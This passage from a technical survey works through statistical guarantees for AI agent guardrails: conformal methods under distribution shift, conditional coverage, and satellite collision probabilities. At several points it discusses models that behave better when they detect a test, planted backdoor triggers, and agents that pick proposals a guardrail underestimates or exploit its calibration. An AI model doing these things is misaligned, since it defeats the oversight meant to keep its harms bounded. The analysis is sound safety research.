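Finally, a model can behave differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system that looks for features found only in test environments and behaves well whenever it finds them. In 2024 they treated this mainly as a theoretical concern. Since then, developers and outside evaluators have reported language models that write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and that misbehave less often when they do. Calibrating on real traffic helps, but an agent might still notice when the reviewers stop checking its work. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention that someone could deliberately plant a behaviour that is set off by a secret trigger and is cryptographically hard to find without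 knowing that trigger.

### How much harm a small shift can add

Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of future actions comes from a source that the log does not represent. If the guardrail lets harm through at a rate $p$ on familiar actions and $q$ on the others, the overall rate is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon q \;\le\; p + \varepsilon.$$

Suppose the company has certified with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 0.01%, which takes 30,000 harmless actions. If 0.1% of next month's actions come from a different distribution and all of them do harm, the overall rate could be as high as 0.11%, eleven times the bound. Collecting more data before the shift hardly helps. Three million harmless actions would reduce the bound on $p$ to 0.0001%, but the overall rate could still be 0.1%.

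The worst case requires $q$ to be close to 1. If only 5% of the unfamiliar actions did harm, the overall rate would be about 0.015%, which many companies could accept. A change in the weather or the customer base is probably closer to this case. Attackers are different because they look for actions that get through and do harm.

The total variation distance, a general measure of shift, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Harm getting past the guardrail is one such event, so its rate cannot change by more than this distance.

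Showing that the distance is small is as hard as showing that harm is rare. Even if the company could recognise every unfamiliar action, it would need to check 30,000 of next month's actions to show that fewer than 0.01% are unfamiliar, and it could use those same actions to measure next month's harm rate directly.

The bound weakens much less if the unusual cases are in the log rather than in future use. If a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the log comes from the future distribution, the harm rate in the log is at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the future rate. The future rate is therefore at most the bound divided by $1-\varepsilon$, so 0.1% contamination raises a bound of 0.01% to 0.01001%. Barber and colleagues prove a version of this for conformal prediction with independent data.

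This asymmetry suggests deliberately including many simulated attacks in the log. If half of the log is ordinary traffic and half is simulated attacks, the bound is too low by at most a factor of two for any future mixture of the two, even one made up entirely of attacks. This guarantee does not cover attacks that the testers did not think to simulate.

### Reweighting the log

If the company knows how next month's actions will differ, it can correct for the difference. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The same weights work in conformal risk control, where the test for a setting $\lambda$ becomes

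$$\frac{w_1L_1(\lambda) + \dots + w_nL_n(\lambda) + w_{n+1}B}{w_1 + \dots + w_n + w_{n+1}} \le \alpha.$$

With equal weights this is the original rule. Suppose large deletions made up 1% of the 10,000 logged actions and will make up 10% of next month's. Each of the 100 logged large deletions then gets a weight of 10, and every other action gets about 0.91. If the next action is a large deletion, the lowest target the company can meet is 10/10,010, or about 0.1%, which is ten times higher than with equal weights. Relying on a few heavily weighted cases also reduces the effective size of the log. By a common rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues use, the 10,000 weighted actions are equivalent to about 5,500 equally weighted ones.

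"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" (Tibshirani et al., 2019) tests weighted conformal prediction on NASA measurements of the noise that wing sections make. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases when there was no shift, but 82.2% when certain cases were oversampled in the test data. The correct weights restored coverage to 90.8%, although it varied more between trials.

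In that experiment, the researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. The company would have to estimate them, perhaps from unlabelled actions. If large deletions turn out to be 20% of next month's actions, their weight should have been 20. The method also assumes that the shift changes only which actions occur, and that a given action remains as likely to do harm as before, which is false if staff have stopped keeping backups. No weight can account for a kind of action that never appeared in the log.

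*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends this idea to data with any kind of dependence. In principle, the company could weight each case by the probability that it came last, given the whole collection of cases. Calculating these weights exactly requires the joint probability of all the data in every possible order. A company that knew this would already have a complete model of how its data arise, so the difficulty now lies in calculating the weights.

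### Trusting recent cases more

Barber and colleagues drop the requirement to know the shift. The company fixes the weights in advance, usually giving recent cases more, and accepts a penalty that depends on how far the distribution has moved. For independent cases and weights between 0 and 1, coverage falls below its target by at most

$$\frac{2\,(w_1d_1 + \dots + w_nd_n)}{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n},$$

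where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the next case. If the data turn out to be exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the weights cost no coverage. The weights of Tibshirani and colleagues lack this protection, because applying them when no shift has happened can break the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) carries the approach over from prediction sets to other losses.

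On the electricity data, weights that shrank by 1% with each step into the past raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, closing most of the gap to the 90% target. Barber and colleagues point out that an additive penalty matters much more when the target error rate is very low, and the company's case confirms this.

If the weights shrink by a factor $\rho$ per action and the distribution moves by at most $\eta$ per action, the penalty is at most $2\eta/(1-\rho)$. Even with a very long log, the lowest target the company can meet is $1-\rho$, because old cases have almost no weight. A smaller $\rho$ reduces the penalty but raises this minimum target. The smallest possible sum of the penalty bound and the minimum target is $2\sqrt{2\eta}$. For this sum to be 0.01%, the distribution can move by only about one part in 800 million per action. At 10,000 actions a day, that is less than half a percentage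 point in a year.

A sudden change is no easier to handle. If it happened $k$ actions ago, the penalty is at most $\rho^k$. Setting $\rho = 0.9999$ puts the floor at 0.01%, but this limit on the penalty then takes about 92,000 actions, or nine days, to fall to 0.01%.

These are worst cases. A sharper version of the bound counts only changes in the scores, which can be far smaller than the changes in the data. But someone still has to judge how fast the scores are changing, and Barber and colleagues leave open whether anyone can tell from the data if the penalty is small. They note that if the next case comes from a distribution that has nothing in common with the log, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

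### Learning from each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method adjusts the error rate it aims for after every case. If $\alpha_t$ is the working error rate at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 when the prediction set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

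A miss makes the next sets larger, and a success makes them slightly smaller. The step size $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method reacts. Over $T$ cases, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T},$$

even if an adversary chooses the data. With their settings of $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, that is 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 cases. They used the method to predict how much share prices would swing. For some shares, a fixed target went badly wrong for long periods, including Fannie Mae's during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation one would expect from chance.

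For the company, a miss is a harmful action that gets through. Suppose the target is 0.01%, the step size is the same, and the guardrail blocks everything whenever $\alpha_t$ is below zero. If $\alpha_1$ equals the target, the number of harmful actions that get through can exceed 0.01% of $T$ by only about one. The method achieves this by blocking too much after each miss. One miss lowers $\alpha_t$ to about −0.5%, and $\alpha_t$ then recovers so slowly that the guardrail blocks the next 9,800 actions.

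The opposite problem is more dangerous, because a long period without harmful proposals allows more harm later. If the agent proposes nothing harmful for a million actions, $\alpha_t$ climbs to about 50% and the guardrail stops blocking anything. An attacker who arrives then can get about 100 harmful actions through before the guardrail starts blocking again. The long-run average is still on target, since 100 in a million is 0.01%.

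The method can also adjust only to harm that has already happened and been noticed. An unnoticed disclosure of private data would count as a success and make the guardrail more lenient. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor to the method and bounds the successor's coverage over shorter periods if coverage changes smoothly with the setting. Even then, the guardrail has to let some harm through before it can adjust.

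Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that holding the average error rate too close to its target makes coverage less stable, even when the data have not shifted. A perfectly calibrated method with a 10% error rate makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases, give or take 30 by chance. A method that must stay within 10 errors of 1,000 has to correct for chance, so its coverage rises and falls unnecessarily. They proved that the constraint has essentially no such effect as long as the permitted gap between the average error rate and the target shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of cases. Constant-step adaptive conformal inference makes the gap shrink like $1/T$, much faster than this limit. Their alternative runs ordinary split conformal prediction and intervenes only when the total number of errors is about to leave the permitted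 range.

### Letting a safe agent regulate a new one

The company can know one shift exactly, the change from its old agent to a new one. Nobody knows how the world will respond to an action, but the company can often calculate how probable the action is under each agent. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to decide how far an untested policy may depart from one already known to be safe enough.

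Let $\pi_0(a\,|\,x)$ be the probability that the safe policy takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(a\,|\,x)$ the same for the new policy. The regulated policy takes each action with a probability proportional to

$$\min\big(\pi(a\,|\,x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a\,|\,x)\big).$$

The regulated policy matches the safe policy when $\beta$ is very small and the new policy when $\beta$ is very large. To choose $\beta$, the company starts from the smallest value and raises it until the weighted test above fails. For each value, it runs the test on the safe policy's log, reweighting each action by its probability under the regulated policy divided by its probability under the safe one.

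For example, suppose the old agent permanently deletes files in 10% of its actions and moves them to a recycle bin in the rest, while the new agent permanently deletes them in 60%. In the old agent's log of 10,000 actions, five of the 1,000 permanent deletions did harm, and no other action did. The old agent's harm rate is about 0.05%, and the company will accept up to 0.1%.

| $\beta$ | Share of permanent deletions | Risk estimate, counting the unseen case as harmful |
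|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 10% | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.20% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 0.36% |

The company would choose a $\beta$ of 0.8. The regulated agent may make permanent deletions somewhat more often than the old agent, but far less often than the new one would. The company generates the regulated agent's actions by drawing proposals from one of the two policies and randomly rejecting some to get the right frequencies, so neither agent needs retraining.

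Loss does not have to fall steadily as $\beta$ shrinks, so the original proof of conformal risk control does not apply. Prinster and colleagues instead prove that the expected loss is at most $\alpha + BKs$, where $K$ is how quickly the weights change with $\beta$, and $s$ is how much the chosen $\beta$ changes on average when one case in the log is replaced. The developer can in principle calculate $K$, because it depends only on the two policies and not on the unknown harms. The theorem requires exact weights, but these take too much computation over several rounds of updates, so the experiments approximate them.

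Only two of the three experiments test the regulator. The other, on medical question answering, tests a related method that sets an ordinary threshold when losses do not fall steadily. This method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and a cautious version of conformal risk control.

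In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, wing noise and healthcare use. An artificial constraint tended to rule out the most informative records. The regulator kept violations at the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming better than those of an unregulated program.

The third experiment was closest to the company's problem. Prinster and colleagues had a small language model propose sequences in a synthetic task that imitates the design of biological molecules, and they retrained it on the results of each round. Without the regulator, the share of invalid sequences rose to almost 80%. The regulator kept that share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than it did without regulation, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

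These results are good evidence that the method controls feedback from an agent's own updates, which none of the earlier repairs does convincingly. However, the limits of 20% and 60% are far above 0.1%, and an invalid sequence only wastes a test. At low targets the usual floor still applies, and the largest weight raises it. The company also has to know that the old agent's harm rate is below the target, which already amounts to having a harm bound.

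The guarantee assumes that the situations the agent faces stay the same, and a model that detects tests can exploit this. Suppose the new agent recognises real use by a cue that never appears in the log, and then puts 99.9% of its probability on a harmful action that the old agent would take 0.1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.8$, the cap reduces that action to 0.08%, but the new agent gave all other actions only 0.1% in total, so rescaling raises the harmful action's probability to 44%. Giving the unused probability to the old agent would keep the harmful action below 0.2%, but that is a different method from the one Prinster and colleagues analysed.

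### What the rival bounds do about shift

The Bayesian bound for data that are not i.i.d. does not require the future to resemble the past, provided the true theory is in the model and has enough prior weight. If staff stop keeping backups in June, the bound still holds when one of the theories allows for that. A bound based on a credal set likewise holds under any shift that the set includes. For example, the company could include every distribution in which at least 99.9% of actions follow the familiar pattern and the rest do anything. If the familiar harm rate is 0.01%, the upper probability of harm is about 0.11%.

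The $\varepsilon$ argument gave the same figure, so a frequentist who adds an allowance for shift and a credal reasoner who includes the same shift report the same bound. In both cases the 0.1% comes from judgement. The Bayesian and credal methods are more useful when somebody knows something specific about the shift. For example, if the payment system ensures that unfamiliar actions do harm at most 5% of the time, the upper probability falls to about 0.015%.

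A learned world model can itself cause distribution shift. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, predict whether a camera-controlled vehicle will stay safe by forecasting future images and passing them to an evaluator. Small forecasting errors accumulate, so after enough steps the images no longer resemble those that trained the evaluator, which becomes overconfident and more often judges unsafe situations to be safe. They adapt the evaluator to the new images without new labels, by pushing it towards confident predictions. On two simulated tasks and a small physical racing car, this kept accuracy high and made such misjudgements substantially rarer. But without labels, the method is unreliable when the shift changes which images are dangerous.

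### Betting against exchangeability

Exchangeability has one practical advantage over realizability or the choice of a credal set, because incoming data can provide evidence against it. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) tests exchangeability with conformal test martingales, which act like the capital of a gambler betting against it.

Each new case gets a score and a p-value, here the share of all scores so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with \$1 and might multiply the stake by $1 + (p - 0.5)$ each time, betting on high p-values. A p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4, and one of 0.2 by 0.7. With exchangeable data the factor then averages 1, so if the company raises an alarm when the stake reaches \$100,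 the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1% by Ville's inequality. If every p-value after a shift were 0.9, the alarm would come after 14 cases. If every one were 0.55, it would come after 95.

The gambler has to bet on the p-values alone. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), a fair bet that uses the full data can never gain or lose anything under exchangeability, so it has no power to detect a violation.

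Vovk and colleagues calibrated models on white wines and then switched to red ones. With the alarm threshold at \$100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 wines, depending on the model and the score. The quickest score ignored the quality labels and measured only how far each wine was from the training examples, which helps when labels are expensive. With the slowest score, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines. The evidence of a change can also stop growing, because the new cases join the comparison group and begin to look normal.

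A martingale may raise an alarm over a harmless shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by estimating how the inputs have changed, reweighting the calibration cases, and betting against the reweighted p-values. The martingale then stays low unless the correction fails or the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. On three datasets where that link changed, the average delay before an alarm was between 116 and 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracks the error rate directly.

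Prinster and colleagues' theorem assumes that each new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The first versions of their paper omitted this assumption, and they added it after finding a counterexample with only three observations. Their experiments satisfy it, but it is doubtful for an agent whose next step depends on what it has just done.

A monitor cannot detect a shift before it starts, and it detects small shifts slowly. Suppose an attacker starts to produce 0.1% of actions, and each one scores higher than all 10,000 logged actions. A gambler who guessed this pattern exactly would need about 2,800 actions on average to reach \$100, and by then about three of the attacker's actions would have gone through. The simple bets that Vovk and colleagues use would take far longer, since one p-value can multiply the stake by at most 1.5. A single catastrophic action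 would not set off the alarm, however strange it was.

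## Average guarantees and the single decision

A marginal guarantee covers only the average over all actions, but the guardrail has to allow or block the action the agent is proposing now. The harm bound can be badly wrong for that action even if next month turns out exactly like the log.

Suppose the company's guardrail is certified to let harm through on at most 0.01% of actions. One action in 10,000 replaces the encryption key for the backups, which makes the old backups unreadable, and the guardrail allows it every time. If these are its only mistakes, the bound is correct, even though the guardrail is wrong about every key replacement. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would lose one set of backups a day on average.

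*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes how a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients. Smaller gaps between groups occur in ordinary data. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the filter erred on 5.75% of all messages, but on 9.1% of the spam and 3.6% of the genuine email.

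For some purposes the average is enough. If every harm causes the same loss, the company's expected loss depends only on the overall harm rate. Prinster and colleagues call a marginal guarantee natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context. The average is a poor guide when a rare kind of action does more damage when it goes wrong, as with the backups, or when its share of traffic can grow. If a new security policy raised key replacements from 0.01% to 1% of actions, the harm rate would rise a hundredfold, even though the guardrail treated each action as before.

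### Why no method covers every action

Conditional coverage would address the weakness of an average guarantee by requiring the prediction set to contain the true outcome at least, say, 95% of the time for each input. However, Vovk proved that no useful method can achieve this for every possible distribution of the data.

The proof starts with any action and groups it with very similar actions that together make up one millionth of traffic. It then compares two worlds that are identical except that these actions are all harmless in one and all harmful in the other. A log of 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of containing none of them, so the two worlds nearly always lead to the same prediction set. In the harmful world, the set must include harm at least 95% of the time, so in the harmless world it must include harm at least 94% of the time. A smaller group brings that figure as close to 95%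 as one likes.

The argument applies to every action, so a guardrail that blocks whenever the set includes harm would have to block about 95% of all proposed actions. A guardrail that blocked 95% of them at random would also meet the guarantee.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur exactly. If the agent runs the same backup command thousands of times in identical circumstances, the company can calibrate on those runs alone. Most actions have a long and varied context, so this seldom helps.

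Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. A crude method that always works is to keep the overall error rate at or below $\alpha\delta$, which keeps the rate in each of these groups at or below $\alpha$. If the rate in one group were higher, that group's errors alone would push the overall rate above $\alpha\delta$. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, the overall coverage must be 99.5%. To keep harm to 0.1% in every group of at least 1%, the company would need an overall rate of 0.001%, and so at least 99,999 labelled actions.

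They proved that, for numerical outcomes such as a change in blood pressure, essentially no method does better than this crude one. When inputs never repeat, some group of inputs contains exactly the cases with the most surprising outcomes, and a guarantee for every group has to hold for that group too.

The most useful number for a guardrail is the probability that the particular action it is checking does harm. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) shows that a distribution-free confidence interval for such a probability cannot shrink to zero length, however much data there is. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of action does harm. Each action might carry a 30% risk, or 30% of them might be certain to do harm and the rest certain not to. If no action ever recurs exactly, both possibilities produce the same logs. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage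 control* (2025) reports similar results for the average and the median outcome, so a similar limit applies to estimates of the expected dollar loss from a single action.

All of these proofs allow similar actions to have unrelated risks. If we assume that risk changes smoothly between similar actions, we can get conditional coverage, at least approximately and with enough data. That assumption is a small world model, and it fails for actions like the key replacement, which may look almost identical to routine security updates.

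### Groups named in advance

Guarantees for particular groups are possible if the company names the groups before it looks at the calibration data. Vovk sorts the calibration cases into categories and calibrates each category separately. When he did this for the spam filter, the error rates became 5.2% for spam and 5.1% for email.

Categories can depend on the outcome as well as the input, as they do here. The company can therefore bound the share of harmful actions that get through, and the bound holds however common harmful actions become, as long as new harmful actions resemble the old ones. But only harmful examples count toward the bound. With the 40 in its log, the lowest miss rate the company can certify on average is 1 in 41, or 2.4%. To certify 0.1%, it would need 999 harmful examples, which would mean logging about 250,000 actions at a harm rate of 0.4%.

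Vovk advises against categories of fewer than about 100 cases, but the usual floor means that low targets require far more. A target of 0.1% in each of 20 kinds of action takes 999 labelled cases of each kind, or about 20,000 in all. At one key replacement a day, the company would wait almost three years to collect enough of them. It could stage them in a copy of its system instead, because calibrating by kind only requires the staged cases to resemble real ones of the same kind.

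Separate calibration does not work when groups overlap. A deletion can be large, can happen at night, and can follow a request from a new employee. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give each group its own adjustment, and set the threshold for a case by adding up the adjustments for all the groups it belongs to. For every group $G$ in the chosen list $\mathcal{G}$, coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ and at most

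$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,\Pr(G)}.$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 cases, coverage can overshoot by up to 2 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of traffic, and by up to 20 points in one that makes up 1%. The error is always on the cautious side, but at a target of 0.1%, even 2 points could mean blocking the whole group. A randomised version of the method has no overshoot.

This method also gives some protection against shift. Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage for a list of groups implies coverage after any change that only alters how common those groups are. If the company lists large deletions as a group, it does not have to predict how many there will be next month, which it had to do when it reweighted the log.

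Other methods cover more kinds of groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the outcome, and Angelopoulos applied his stability argument to predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups of race and sex. Guarantees that hold with high confidence for the particular log drawn are harder to obtain. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the shortfall in coverage for every group at once, but with 20 groups and 10,000 cases, its simplest bound is vacuous for a group that makes up 10% of the cases. The paper later tightens this bound.

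Barber and colleagues also looked at groups made up of all cases within some distance of a given case, which is closer to what a patient would want to know. Whether this works depends on how many numbers describe a case. With 10,000 calibration cases, no method improves on the crude one if a case is described by 20,001 or more numbers. Their positive result, for groups of at least 10%, requires the number to be much smaller than about 12. Language models represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, far too many for that result, so the company would have to choose a few features that matter, and it could easily leave out the one that distinguishes a key replacement from a routine update.

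### Estimating each action's risk

The company can also estimate the risk of each action with a model and keep a marginal guarantee in case the model is wrong. *ReCIRC* (Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a threshold is not a measure of risk. A score of 0.3 might go with a 0.02% chance of harm for a file deletion and a 1% chance for a money transfer, so a single threshold would be too strict for deletions or too lax for transfers.

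Their method uses two sets of labelled data:

1. On the first set, train a model to predict the expected loss for each input at each threshold.
2. For any risk budget $a$, use the model to find the least cautious threshold at which the predicted loss for that input is at most $a$.
3. On the second set, use conformal risk control to choose the largest budget that meets the target on average.

Conformal risk control now adjusts the budget, and its proof still applies, so the average guarantee holds however bad the predictions are. The expected loss for an input is at most the budget plus the largest amount by which the model underestimates that input's risk, so good predictions also keep the risk roughly under control for each input.

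Resende and colleagues compared this with a single shared threshold on three synthetic and five real tasks, always with a target of 10%. They grouped the test cases, mostly by how hard they were to predict, and recorded the loss in the worst group. These are the results for the real tasks.

| Task | Worst group, shared threshold | Worst group, ReCIRC | Change in average prediction size |
|---|---|---|---|
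| Marking polyps in images | 39.4% | 10.9% | +45% |
| Assigning topics to texts | 17.2% | 11.4% | +207% |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 18.5% | −29% |
| Predicting insurance costs | 20.2% | 12.8% | −29% |
| Predicting superconductor temperatures | 14.6% | 13.3% | −12% |

The shared threshold missed almost 40% of polyp pixels on the hardest images while meeting its target on average. An earlier adaptive method did almost as well as the new one on those images, missing 11.5%. The new method tripled the number of topic labels needed for the texts but narrowed the intervals for insurance costs. It also uses up labelled data to train the risk model. None of the tests comes near the company's problem, where the target is 0.1% or lower and the dangerous group may be one action in 10,000. A risk model trained on only one or two key replacements will probably rate them like other security updates.

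If a guardrail can only allow or block actions, and blocked actions carry no risk, a budget of $a$ means allowing every action with an estimated harm probability of at most $a$. The calibrated budget can be much higher than the target. Suppose the company's 10,000 logged actions consist of 9,800 with a 0.01% risk, 100 with a 6% risk and 100 with a 33% risk, which together account for about 40 harms. With a target of 0.1%, up to nine harmful actions may pass. The first two groups produce about seven, so the guardrail allows every action in both, including those with a 6% chance of harm.

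The company can fix this by setting its own limit per action, say 0.5%, and blocking any action that exceeds either the limit or the calibrated budget. Extra blocking cannot raise the loss here, so the average guarantee still holds, and the limit protects single decisions to the extent that the estimates are right.

### An agent that searches for approval

An agent that can choose among actions may make a guardrail's average accuracy irrelevant. Suppose the estimated risk is accurate for 95% of actions and ten times too low for the other 5%. If the agent proposes a single action, the chance that its estimate is too low is 5%. If the agent thinks of 20 equally risky ways to do the task and submits the one with the lowest estimate, the chance is 64%. The agent need not intend harm or know how the guardrail works. Training that penalises it for blocked actions could have the same effect.

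The same thing happens wherever people act on the most attractive predictions. Gibbs and colleagues point out that intervals for how strongly drug candidates bind to their target can have the right coverage on average while understating the uncertainty for the most promising compounds, which are the ones a laboratory would make. Prinster and colleagues note that a conformal guarantee for each fixed policy stops holding once a developer uses the prediction sets to choose among policies. The company had the same problem when it kept the best-looking of 100 guardrail designs.

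The simplest correction is to divide the allowed rate of harm by the number of candidates. Suppose at most 0.1% of ordinary actions are both harmful and allowed by the guardrail, and the agent draws 100 candidates from the same distribution as those actions. The chance that any of the 100 is both harmful and allowed is at most 10%, so the same bound holds for the one it picks, however it chooses. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires a rate of 0.001% per candidate, and hence the same 99,999 labelled actions as before. Conformal policy control, from Prinster and colleagues, uses a similar idea. Picking one of 100 draws makes no action more than 100 times as probable as it was, and their method limits that ratio directly.

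The company can also calibrate after the search. It lets the agent search with the guardrail in place, labels the actions that come out, and applies the rule of three to them. This accounts for any amount of searching, provided that neither the agent nor the guardrail changes afterwards. A new threshold would bring back the feedback problem, because it changes which actions the agent proposes.

Some recent methods build the decision into the guarantee. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) aims for coverage within each group of cases that lead to the same decision. These groups depend on the decision rule, so nobody can list them beforehand. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a phone's screen, targets the rate of harm among the actions the agent executes. For the company, a bound of this kind would rule out the guardrail that meets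 a 0.1% target across all proposals even though 2% of the actions it allows are harmful. But the bound accounts for the guardrail's choices and not the agent's, so if the agent starts searching harder after calibration, the allowed actions no longer resemble those in the log.

None of these corrections covers an agent that studies each refusal and adapts its next attempt. Its attempts do not come from a fixed distribution, so no multiplier can correct the guarantee for them. A guarantee against that agent would have to hold for every action it could find, which is the conditional coverage that Vovk showed cannot be achieved without assumptions. In practice, the damage from such a search depends on whether the guardrail's mistakes are scattered or concentrated. Jawad and colleagues' certified prompt still missed at most 7% of attacks after 100 tries at each, which suggests that a blocked attack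 tended to stay blocked when reworded. Their attackers varied the attacks without learning the guardrail's weak points, so a capable agent might succeed more often.

### The probability of this action

A Bayesian would say the whole difficulty comes from asking for the wrong quantity. Someone deciding about a key replacement needs the probability that this replacement will do harm, given everything known about it. The guardrail's record on 10,000 other actions matters only as evidence about that probability. The astronaut in Jaynes's example objected in the same way to averages over imaginary vehicles.

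The Bayesian approach also deals with selection. An exact posterior accounts for all the data, including the scores of rejected actions, so choosing an action based on those data does not make its probability wrong. Bengio and colleagues' cautious bound has a similar strength because it holds for every possible action at once. However long an agent searches, it will not find an action whose risk of harm the bound underestimates, provided the guardrail has kept the true theory.

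Frequentists reply that such a probability is only as reliable as the model that produced it. The result on yes-or-no outcomes implies that anyone who reports a 2% probability of harm for a particular action has assumed something about which actions are alike. A guardrail that only approximates the posterior is also vulnerable, again, to a search that finds actions whose risk it underestimates.

The company cannot check a probability of 2% against a single outcome, but it can gather all the actions that the model rated between 1% and 3% and check whether about 2% of them did harm. Resende and colleagues recommend a check like this for their risk budgets, both overall and within groups, and warn that errors in opposite directions can cancel out inside a group. The check is itself a frequentist test with the usual sample-size requirements. A few hundred cases provide a good deal of evidence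 about a rating of 2%, but very little about one of 0.01%.

The evidence so far favours using a model for the single decision, with calibration as a check on it. Model-based estimates lowered the worst-group loss in all eight of Resende and colleagues' experiments, though only modestly in some. Those tasks had plenty of data and a lenient target. In the exploding-bandit game, some cautious Bayesian guardrails usually underestimated the risk from the most dangerous arms, even though the true theory was in the model. Neither result comes from a setting like satellite collision avoidance, where operators act on one probability at a time and the harm is rare and severe.

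A calibration log of any practical size would have helped little with the key replacement. One line in the documentation about old backups needing the old key would have been enough for a model that took it into account. A model without that line would rate the action as routine, and the company would have only its bound on the average.

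## Satellite collisions: Bayesian probability and error rates on a real hazard

When another object is about to pass close to a satellite, the operator has to decide whether to move the satellite. Dozens of close passes occur every day in low Earth orbit, but collisions are extremely rare. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) counts only one that operators failed to prevent, the 2009 crash between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. A collision scatters debris that can destroy other satellites.

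Satellite operators use a collision probability that amounts to a Bayesian posterior, while critics want rules with a known error rate. Both sides have tested their methods on real tracking records, so satellite collisions are probably the best-documented case of the two kinds of bound being applied to the same rare disaster.

### How worse data lower the probability

Tracking data give an estimate of each object's position and velocity, and of how large the errors could be. Software projects both objects forward to their closest approach. The objects usually pass each other so fast that only the plane perpendicular to their relative motion matters. In that plane, analysts centre a bell-shaped distribution on the second object's estimated position and draw a circle around the first, with a radius $R$ equal to the sum of the two objects' radii. The collision probability is the share of the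 distribution that falls inside the circle. Operators typically act when it reaches one in 10,000.

Suppose the error has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions, and $\sigma$ is several times $R$. If $D$ is the estimated miss distance, the collision probability is approximately

$$p \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\,e^{-D^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

Noisier data have two opposite effects. The exponential grows, because the true distance could be much smaller than the estimate. The fraction shrinks, because the distribution spreads over a larger area and less of it lies inside the circle. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, give these values for an estimated miss distance of five times the combined radius:

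| Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| $1.6R$ | 0.21% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.47% |
| $20R$ | 0.12% |
| $160R$ | 0.002% |

Engineers call the decline in the lower rows probability dilution. Real passes often move through the table from bottom to top. Operators usually discover a pass about a week ahead, when the uncertainty is large and the probability low. The probability rises as tracking improves, then drops sharply in the last days if the objects are going to miss.

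### Collision courses that look safe

The same formula shows how often operators would miss a real collision. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit. Because of noise, the estimated distance $D$ is not zero. If one could repeat the tracking many times, the exponential in the formula would be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Operators who act only when the probability reaches a threshold $\tau$ therefore miss a share of direct hits equal to about

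$$\frac{2\tau\sigma^2}{R^2},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. With a combined radius of 10 metres, an uncertainty of 100 metres and a threshold of one in 10,000, they miss 2%. Carpenter and colleagues got the same figure from 10,000 simulated predictions. An operator who took the threshold to mean one missed collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200.

Balch and colleagues calculated how often operators would identify a direct hit using a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, the collision probability above which NASA's analysts treated a pass as high-risk. Operators would identify 91.2% of direct hits at an uncertainty of $10R$, but only 64.8% at $20R$. Above about $34R$ they would identify none, because even an estimated distance of zero gives a probability below the threshold. For a combined radius $R$ of five metres, that limit is about 170 metres, and uncertainties in predicting satellite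 passes are usually hundreds of metres.

### The false confidence theorem

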